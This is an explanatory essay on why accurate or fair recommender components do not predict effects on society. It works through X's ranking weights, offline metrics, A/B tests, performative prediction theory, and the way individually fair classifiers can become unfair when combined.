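# Why aligning the components of a recommender system does not predict its effects on society

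## How a recommender system is built and what aligning its parts means

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The items may be songs, films, products, job advertisements or, on social media, posts by other users. Most large platforms rank items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely a user is to react to an item in each of these ways, and the items with the highest estimates appear first.

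A recommender system builds a feed using a chain of components, some learned from data and some written by hand. Each has a narrow task, such as finding posts on a topic, predicting whether a user will reply or flagging spam. Engineers can test a component against its own target and correct it when it misses, but how much this work reveals about the system's effect on a society is disputed. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that accurate predictions about individuals can coexist with growing polarization and worse mental health, because the behaviour that is easiest to predict is fast and emotional and often differs from what people want on reflection. Her article builds a framework from other researchers' findings and reports no new experiment, and she acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains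 under debate. There is also a serious case, based on large experiments, that ranking changes political attitudes very little.

### One request for a feed

X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an unsigned walkthrough of the version X released in August 2026, describes what happens when a user opens the app.

The system starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts from two sources. One service keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

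The ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. Most are probabilities that the user will like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, or follow, mute or block its author. A few are quantities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, on X's January 2026 release, describes the masking that keeps candidates from influencing one another's scores, which lets the system store and reuse each score. Thirty-five posts that each draw angry replies make an angry feed, but because the model scores each post separately, none of its predictions measures how angry the feed is as a whole.

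A formula combines the predictions into one score per post, and hand-written rules adjust that score. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system may lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, so that newcomers get some audience. Another step penalizes posts that are too similar to each other.

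Fifty posts remain after ranking, and the user sees thirty-five. The extra posts are there because visibility filters then remove some for spam or rule-breaking. The filters apply 26 fewer checks to posts from authors the user follows, so the same post can disappear from one person's feed and appear in another's. Finally, the system inserts advertisements, sometimes reordering posts so that an advertisement sits next to suitable material.

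What the user does next becomes training data. Lerman describes a cycle that runs from behaviour to data, algorithm, exposure and back to behaviour, which researchers call a feedback loop. The log contains reactions only to posts that the ranker showed, so each new model is trained on data filtered by its predecessor. Users and creators may also adapt to what the feed shows them. Theorists use the term "performativity" for the causal influence of a prediction on what it predicts.

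### The weighted score

The step that turns many predictions into one ranking is simple arithmetic. If p₁ is the predicted probability of a like, p₂ that of a reply and so on, and each w is a weight that the company chooses, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Twitter released its code and weights on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* (2023) that no major platform had published such a formula before, and that Twitter kept the weights out of the code because it changed them too often. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool built on the release, the 2023 ranker predicted fifteen kinds of engagement. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for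 a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply.

Suppose two posts compete for the same place in a feed. Post A is a pleasant photograph of a local park, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a jibe at supporters of a political party, with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Counting only these two reactions:

A = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185

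B = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.55

Post B's score is three times post A's. This can happen even when every prediction in the example is exactly right, so that if each post were shown to a thousand such users, A would get 100 likes and 10 replies, and B would get 20 likes and 40 replies. Better predictions would not change the order, because it depends on the weights, which tests of the predictors don't cover.

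Post A leads by 8 percentage points on likes and post B by 3 points on replies, so B ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as much as a like. The ratio is well above that in every published version of the weights. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that the weights Twitter first posted in 2023 counted a reply as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, a ratio of 54. The company halved the reply weight soon afterwards, which reduced the ratio to 27. For the August 2026 code, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives about 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of about 10.

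| Version of the weights | Like | Reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as first posted | 0.5 | 27 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| 2023, revised | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.55 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a weight 27 times larger for a reply than for a like does not make one reply equivalent to 27 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Replies are also not always hostile, since a request for advice draws them too.

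The formula also has large negative weights, which the example leaves out. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a user's running commentary on each release of the code, puts the August weight on a tap of "not interested" at −43.2. B's lead in August was 0.11, so an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point in the predicted chance of "not interested" would wipe it out. Whether a jibe at a political party carries that penalty depends on the viewer, since the party's opponents may be delighted with it.

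X has kept changing the weights. On Mick's reading, by early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72, and X had added labels for posts that fish for replies. These labels remove the points a post gets for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was active. If it was, and post B gets the label, B's score would fall to 0.014, while A would get 0.071 from likes alone, so A would now rank above B.

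### What people mean by aligning a component

Component alignment means making a component meet its own stated target. It covers several kinds of work, and engineers can do one well and another badly.

The target is often accuracy, meaning that the model should distinguish posts a user will reply to from posts the user will ignore. Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 4% of the cases to which it assigns a 4% chance of a reply get one. A model can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking if it gives every post the platform's average reply rate. If it instead doubles every true probability, it still ranks posts correctly by replies, but it is badly calibrated. This error matters in a weighted sum because doubling all the reply predictions has the same effect as doubling the reply weight. Such a doubling is the only difference between the two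 2023 rows in the table.

Fairness constraints require a component to treat groups alike in some measurable respect. A toxicity classifier might have to wrongly flag comments as toxic at the same rate for speakers of different dialects, or a ranker might have to give comparable exposure to comparable creators from different groups. The choice of measure is contestable. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) observes that the fairness metrics in the research literature were generally developed without consulting the people they concern.

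Toxicity filters estimate the probability that a post is insulting or threatening, and hide or demote the post if that probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent posts. X uses high-recall spam filters, which catch a large share of spam, on posts by strangers and accepts the false alarms, but it exempts posts from accounts the user follows. A classifier with the same error rates can therefore have different effects depending on the stage at which the company applies it. Platforms also often demote borderline posts without telling anyone. Narayanan criticized Twitter for withholding even the training code for most of its safety classifiers.

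The most ambitious kind of component alignment relies on users' judgments rather than their behaviour. The platform asks users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer, and adds that prediction to the score or ranks by it alone. The aim is to follow stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked. These can differ from the preferences inferred from behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an experiment on Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking picked for them. Training on ratings partly addresses Lerman's complaint about reactive behaviour. But the model still predicts one person's judgment of one post, and a reader may sincerely value a post that makes him think worse of his neighbours.

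### Offline metrics and A/B tests

Developers usually test a new ranker offline, on a log of past user behaviour, before releasing it. They hide part of the log, have the model predict it, and score the predictions. The traditional score for predicted ratings is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. For ranked lists, precision is the share of recommended items that the user engaged with, and recall is the share of the items the user engaged with that appear in the list.

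Suppose the hidden log contains four posts that a user liked, and the model's top five includes two of them, in first and fourth place. Precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4. A third common score, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), is also higher when liked posts appear earlier in the list. A liked post at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), so the two posts total 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. An ideal list, with all four liked posts at the top, would total 2.56. The nDCG is 1.43/2.56, or 0.56.

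All of these scores measure how well a model's output matches past behavior. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) object that such a test credits a model for finding what the user found anyway, when the purpose of a recommender is to find something better. If the model recommends an excellent post that the old system never showed, the log contains no reaction to it, and the test counts the recommendation as a miss. Statistical methods can adjust for what the old system showed, but they cannot supply the missing reaction. Researchers often rely on only a few such scores. A review cited by Said and colleagues covered research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022 and found that 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer.

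Companies therefore also run A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the current ranker (A) or a modified one (B), wait some days or weeks, and compare averages such as time spent, replies sent, the share of users who return or the answers to a short survey. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the ranker, so the test provides causal evidence about the live system that offline scores cannot provide.

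A company running such a test learns only about the outcomes it chose to record, which seldom include partisan hostility, and only over the period it chose. People in group A also read and answer posts by people in group B, so comparing the groups can miss effects that spread between them. X's code allows a more fine-grained experiment. It sorts pairs of post and viewer into a hundred stable buckets and can withhold a chosen percentage of them, though the default is zero. Comparing those buckets could show how one post affects one viewer's activity, but it would be a poor way to learn how years of such posts affect a country.

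### Component, system and population

Results at three levels are easy to confuse. Component-level results show whether a part meets its target, such as whether the reply predictor is calibrated. System-level results concern what users experience, including the mix of posts in their feeds and the time they spend there. Societal outcomes are properties of a whole population, including people who never open the app, such as how hostile partisans are to each other or what kinds of content creators produce.

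Burke and colleagues find that research evaluating recommender systems has focused almost exclusively on the experience of the user who receives the recommendations. They list others with a stake: the creators of the items, those upstream of the creators (a songwriter whose song someone else performs), those downstream of the user (children whose teacher uses a recommender to help pick their books), and third parties who have no dealings with the system. Voters in an election would be among the third parties, whether or not they use social media.

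Even a single component's effect on something as simple as audience size can't be calculated from the code. Twitter's public 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan explained that subscribers' reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor, because a higher score moves a post up some feeds and makes no difference in others, and whether users react to the post affects later scores. The true gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, and only Twitter could measure it, by experiment.

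The claim to be tested is that two deployments can have identical component scores and different societal outcomes, so the scores alone are not enough to predict the outcomes. The weighted-score example shows that identical scores can go with different system outputs, since the same predictors with the same accuracy produce different feeds under different weights. For populations, the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, is close to a pure case. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. The ranking component was a plain count, with no error in it. Yet the popularity of songs varied widely across identical settings, and a song's quality, as listeners in a control condition judged it, was a poor guide to its success. This result concerns taste in music on a small site and cannot establish anything about politics.

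This claim is often made alongside two stronger ones, that components are unimportant and that recommenders do harm, but it implies neither. The label for reply bait reversed the order of posts A and B, and a component with that much influence may well change a society too, but it is hard to know beforehand in which direction and by how much. An outcome that component scores fail to predict may be good, bad or nil. If ranking hardly affects a society, "no change" is the right forecast for every system, and component scores add nothing to it. Evidence of small effects therefore bears on how much the gap between component scores and societal outcomes matters in practice. The claim would be false if a component score dependably tracked a societal outcome across platforms and countries, so that, for example, a given cut in measured toxicity brought a predictable fall in partisan hostility.

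### Measuring a change in a population

Among the societal outcomes relevant here, researchers have most closely studied affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own political party and toward the other one. Surveys often measure warmth on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. If her warmth toward both parties drops by ten points, the gap stays at 50 even though she likes both less, so careful studies report warmth toward the other party separately.

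Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. If gaps in polarization have an SD of 25 points, an intervention that narrows the average gap by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. Nobody would notice that change in a friend, and people must judge separately whether it matters across a hundred million people.

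People in experiments do not always follow their assignment. Suppose a study assigns 1,000 users to a chronological feed and 400 of them switch back. Dropping those 400 would make the comparison unreliable, since people who find the new feed dull may differ in their politics from people who keep it. Researchers therefore usually measure the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. If the new feed lowers the gap by 5 points for the 600 who keep it and does nothing for the others, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. This understates the feed's effect on those who use it, but describes fairly well what would happen if a platform gave everyone the feed and let them switch back.

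Each such estimate has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The interval matters most when a study finds no effect. An estimate of zero with an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 points on the 100-point scale is good evidence that any average effect in that study was tiny, but with an interval from −8 to 8, a large effect in either direction is still possible.

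## Theory of predictions that change what they predict

Standard machine-learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that models do not affect. A click predictor on a large platform routinely violates this assumption. When it gives a video a high score, the system places the video near the top of the feed, and more people click on it than otherwise would have. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such effects, contrasts this self-fulfilling prediction with a self-negating one, such as a navigation service's prediction of light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it. Theorists have defined accuracy for these conditions, and in one of their simplest examples the predictor with the lowest loss also pushes two groups of users furthest apart.

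### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes the activity it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him, as did Herbert Simon in separate work on elections. They asked whether a public forecast can influence events and still turn out to be correct.

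A published forecast ŷ leads to an outcome R(ŷ), both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose a road would be 80% full if a navigation service predicted no traffic, and every 10 points of predicted congestion reduce actual congestion by 5 points, so that R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 80% then produces 40%, and a forecast of 40% produces 60%, but a forecast of 53.3% comes true.

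Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. If the graph is drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts at the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, where it cannot be above it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

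More than one prediction may be able to come true if it were published. If voters like to back a winner, a poll giving a candidate 45% and a poll giving her 55% could each prove accurate, but she would lose in the first case and win in the second. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one poll over the other.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, carried this idea over to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives, for each θ that a company could deploy, the data D(θ) that its deployment would produce. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, then the loss that matters after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, is

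PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to test them. A good model can therefore be defined in two ways. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data produced by deploying the first model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

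A company can check stability with ordinary logs by deploying a model, retraining on the data it collects, and seeing whether the new model beats the old one on those data. It has no comparable check for optimality, because the logs don't show how people would have behaved under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

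How far stable and optimal models differ depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by some distance changes the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. If ε is zero, nobody reacts, and the stable and optimal models are the same as the model ordinary machine learning would find.

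### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining. In the idealized version, each new model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upward everywhere with a curvature of at least γ, so it has one well-defined minimum.
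- The loss is smooth in the data. Changing a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, taken with respect to the parameters, by at most β.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so by smoothness the slopes of their loss curves differ by at most βεd. If a loss curve has curvature γ, moving its minimum by some distance requires changing its slope by at least γ times that distance. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1 and every round of retraining brings the models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one model is unchanged by retraining and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

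If any one condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so the outcome y is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. If θ is 1, the outcomes are 0 and retraining sets θ to 0. The outcomes are then 1, retraining sets θ back to 1, and the cycle repeats. No model is stable, although θ = ½ is optimal. In another counterexample the loss is linear, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however weakly people react.

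Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which a company can search for the optimum efficiently. Large recommenders probably don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss of a deep neural network is not convex in its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes the convexity requirement by measuring how people react to changes in predictions instead of changes in parameters.

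### Two groups of users

An example that Perdomo and colleagues present as a biased coin shows what these definitions can mean for a population. In recommender terms, let x = +1 for users who have watched cookery videos before and x = −1 for an equal number who have not. The probability that a user clicks on a new cookery video is

½ + (m + et)x

and the model predicts ½ + tx. Here m is the difference in taste that exists without any model, t is the parameter that the company trains, and e is the strength of the reaction to predictions, which might arise because videos with higher predictions get better places in the feed. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none). Let m = 0.1 and e = 0.3.

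With t = 0, the model predicts 50% for everyone, and the groups click at rates of 60% and 40%. Engineers who train on this data get t = 0.1. Once they deploy that model, the rates move to 63% and 37%, and retraining gives t = 0.13. Each round of retraining moves t 70% of the remaining distance to its stable value, m/(1 − e) = 0.143. The optimal value of t is m/(1 − 2e) = 0.25.

| Deployed model | Predicted click rates | Actual click rates | Gap between groups | Expected loss |
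|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 20 points | 0.2500 |
| t = 0.143 (stable) | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 28.6 points | 0.2296 |
| t = 0.25 (optimal) | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 35 points | 0.2250 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss and the widest gap. It is also badly calibrated, overstating one group's click rate by 7.5 points and understating the other's by as much. This miscalibration adds 0.075², or about 0.006, to its squared error. The rest of the error comes from the unpredictability of the clicks themselves, p(1 − p), which is greatest when the click rate p is 50%. The model still has the lowest loss because it moves the groups' click rates away from 50%. This reduces the error from unpredictability from 0.230 to 0.219, which more than offsets the error from miscalibration.

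The stable model, by contrast, passes any calibration test, even though deploying it has widened the gap from 20 points to 28.6. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) generalizes this observation. It shows how to construct predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It treats the value of such predictors as a separate question.

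In the same example, two deployments can have identical component scores and opposite outcomes. A second platform could have e = −0.3, perhaps because users tire of videos the system keeps recommending. Before deployment, its data are the same as the first platform's, so its engineers train the same model, t = 0.1, and measure the same offline loss of 0.24. After deployment, the gap grows to 26 points on the first platform and shrinks to 14 on the second.

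These numbers are invented, and real users do not respond linearly. The example proves that accuracy and division within a population can rise together, but it is no evidence that they usually do.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a company has deployed model φ and is considering model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss that θ would have after deployment into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

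The term before the bracket is the loss of θ on existing data. Reducing it is called learning, and is what machine learning usually does. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the change in people's behaviour, and reducing that is called steering.

In the two-group example, let φ be the stable model and θ the optimal one. On existing data θ has a loss of 0.2411, worse than the 0.2296 of φ, the model already in use, so engineers who test offline would reject θ. Deploying θ would change users' behaviour enough to lower its loss by 0.0161, to 0.2250, so its whole improvement over φ comes from steering users.

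No amount of data from φ can reveal the steering term, because the term depends on D(θ), which does not exist until someone deploys θ. A second platform could have users who do not react to predictions (e = 0) and groups that differ more in taste (m = 0.143). If both platforms ran the stable model, their logs would be statistically identical, so an analyst with only the logs could not tell the platforms apart. But switching to t = 0.25 would widen the gap and lower the loss on the original platform, while on the second it would leave the gap at 28.6 points and raise the loss.

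In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish optimizing on historical data from optimizing on the data that follow deployment, which includes A/B testing. This distinction applies to any objective, including clicks and viewing time. A company may therefore steer its users without anyone having planned it, by trying variants on live traffic and keeping those with the best results. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could make its audience more predictable by rewarding creators for consistency, or raise engagement by recommending addictive videos.

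### Measuring the power to steer

How much a company can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the company would cause:

P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is user u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, E is the expected value, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. The exact definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action attains the maximum. An investigator has to decide what data to put into z, such as the hours someone spends on radical videos or the number of clicks that go to a competitor. A company may have great power over one and little over the other.

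Under regularity conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times the company's performative power P, so a company with no performative power can do no better by steering than by learning. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power and that personalization increases a firm's power. Two firms offering perfect substitutes have none, since users can switch without losing anything. Social networks are poor substitutes for each other when all of a user's friends are on one of them, so the result for perfect substitutes probably has little bearing on feeds.

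The definition is practical because P is at least as large as the measured effect of any single action. Hardt and colleagues get a lower bound from a published estimate that moving a search advertisement up one position raised its click rate by 0.0048, or 21%.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The extension recorded about 57,000 queries over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%. The effect of position on Bing looked even larger, but the participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate.

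The experiment was modelled on an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to estimate power over a competitor from clicks on a page. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and the average distortion there is 0.8 × 66%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

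These effects on where people click are strong, but they are a weak guide to political attitudes, since a person may click on whatever is at the top without changing their views. Generalizing from single users to a population also assumes that one user's clicks do not affect another's. This is plausible for web searches over a short period, but much less so on a social network.

### Memory and competing platforms

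In the basic theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, but real habits take time to form. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review extensions in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the deployed model. Retraining still converges in these extensions under a stronger sensitivity condition, but gradual changes in behaviour make short tests misleading. If behaviour moves a tenth of the remaining way toward its new level each week, a two-week A/B test measures only 19% of the eventual change.

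Other extensions model several companies training on a population that reacts to all of them. Retraining can again converge if the companies' losses and the population's reactions are regular enough. Each company's distribution map depends on what its competitors have deployed, so a measurement of its influence may go out of date when a competitor changes its ranking.

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms may show a recommender stuck at a stable but poor model. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign in 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The boost succeeded in delivering reminders, which reached 18.5%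 of the users assigned to it and 2.3% of the control group. But late-night use in the assigned group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to retraining. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence to correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that evidence, and later updates put more celebrity content in the feeds.

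The platform assigned users at random, so the increase in use is well established, but its cause is less certain. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with changes in the mix of recommended videos and differences between users. But viewers could also have formed a new habit that outlasted the campaign, and the recommender would have adapted its recommendations to that habit. The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the extra 16% of users who received a reminder, their use would have had to rise by about 13% of the average user's, or roughly a quarter of an hour a day, after one boosted clip of under thirty seconds.

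### Detecting performativity

A company that wants to know whether its predictions change outcomes cannot simply compare people with high and low predictions, because a good model gives high predictions to people who would have clicked anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomizing the predictions. The system treats some people as if the model had predicted a click and others as if it had predicted none, regardless of their features, and a standard test checks whether the outcomes differ. If the two click rates are a and b, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

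N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. In the two-group example, acting on random predictions of 75% and 25% would give average click rates of 57.5% and 42.5%, and about 85 people per group would be enough. To distinguish a click rate of 4.0% from one of 4.1% takes about 300,000 per group. Even then the test would find the difference only about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which an average result just reaches significance. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". A large platform could detect many effects that would stay hidden from an outside researcher with a few thousand volunteers.

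Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), though the effect was negligible, and found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The shop randomized positions, not predictions, so this is at best indirect evidence about performativity. The test also compares averages, so it may find nothing if a high prediction attracts one group of users and repels another, and the two reactions cancel out.

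Detecting that people react is easier than learning the distribution map. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence regions for retrained models and for the stable model they approach. The method requires an estimate of how the data shift when the parameters change, obtained by deploying one slightly altered version for each parameter. This is feasible for a policy with few parameters, such as a set of prices or perhaps the few dozen weights in a ranking formula, but not for a neural network with millions of them.

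Companies often try a new model on some users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a trial can reveal when people react to predictions. In the worst case, the trial users behave as the model predicts, which makes it look accurate, and the wider population then does the opposite. The paper proves limits on how wrong the model can be after release. These guarantees weaken as the predictions change people's behaviour more, although retraining on the altered sample can sometimes strengthen them. The paper illustrates this with German employment records, where predictions of long-term unemployment determine who gets job training. Assigning more people to training changes more lives but makes it less certain how the model will perform on the next group.

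### Whose loss, and compared with what

A performatively optimal model is optimal only by the loss that someone chose. In the two-group example, the loss contains only prediction errors, so the gap between the groups has no weight. A platform could add the gap to the loss and the mathematics would still work, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce the gap by one point. That amount may be zero for cookery videos and large for videos that attack a political party.

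One also cannot judge a prediction's effect by whether it comes true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can follow up with them. If the follow-up works, the patients stay well and the predictions turn out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, a patient who might have lived dies and the prediction counts as correct, so a score for accuracy would favour this harmful model over the first.

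Fairness constraints have a similar weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite research on lending in which training a model to meet standard fairness criteria did not necessarily help the disadvantaged group in the long run. When a borrower cannot repay a loan, the lender loses money and the borrower ends up poorer, but ordinary training ignores the harm to the borrower. A lender could therefore meet the fairness criteria and still make the group worse off.

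De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that institutions should judge models by their effects, and that it is a political matter to decide whose desired effects count and what baseline to measure against. They recommend current practice as the baseline. In the two-group example, the optimal model widens the gap by 6.4 points compared with the retrained model it would replace, and by 15 points compared with treating everyone alike. A company deciding on an update would naturally look at the smaller number, but a regulator asking how personalization has affected the population would need the larger one.

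## Models of combined classifiers, conflicted users and competing creators

In the theory of performative prediction, a model changes the behaviour of the people it describes. A component that meets its own target can also have bad effects because of the components around it, because its users do things they would rather not do, or because creators change what they make to suit it. Theorists have models of each case that can be worked through by hand, and in each model, improving the component does help the whole under some conditions.

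### Two fair advertisers and one slot

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a strict definition of fairness. Each task has a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much any two people differ for that task. A classifier is fair if the two people's chances of selection never differ by more than this measure. Two equally qualified engineers must therefore have the same chance of being shown a job advertisement, but a seller of household goods may treat them differently if only one has a new baby.

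Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified, but only Ann is a new parent. An employer bids for the attention of each with probability 50%. A household advertiser bids for Ann with probability 80% and for Beth with probability 20%, a difference its own measure allows. The page has one slot, which the household advertiser wins whenever both bid because it pays more. If p is its chance of bidding and p′ is the employer's, a user sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′. This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for Ann and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for Beth. Each classifier is fair alone, but together they show the job to Beth four times as often as to Ann.

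A different rule for choosing the winner doesn't necessarily help. If the page tosses a coin when both advertisers bid, Ann's chance is 30% and Beth's is 45%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks that distinguish between people, and any such rule, some pair of individually fair classifiers becomes unfair when combined. They don't prove that most pairs do, but they cite field research in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same people.

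Correcting one component can hide the problem. Suppose half of all qualified women are in Ann's position, and the other half, like all qualified men, are in Beth's. The job advertisement then reaches 25% of the women and 40% of the men. The employer notices and raises its bidding for women from 50% to 80%, which brings the women's average to 40%. But the advertisement now reaches 16% of new mothers and 64% of other women, so the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 48. If the law forbids the employer to collect data on parental status, it would not find this gap in its own tests.

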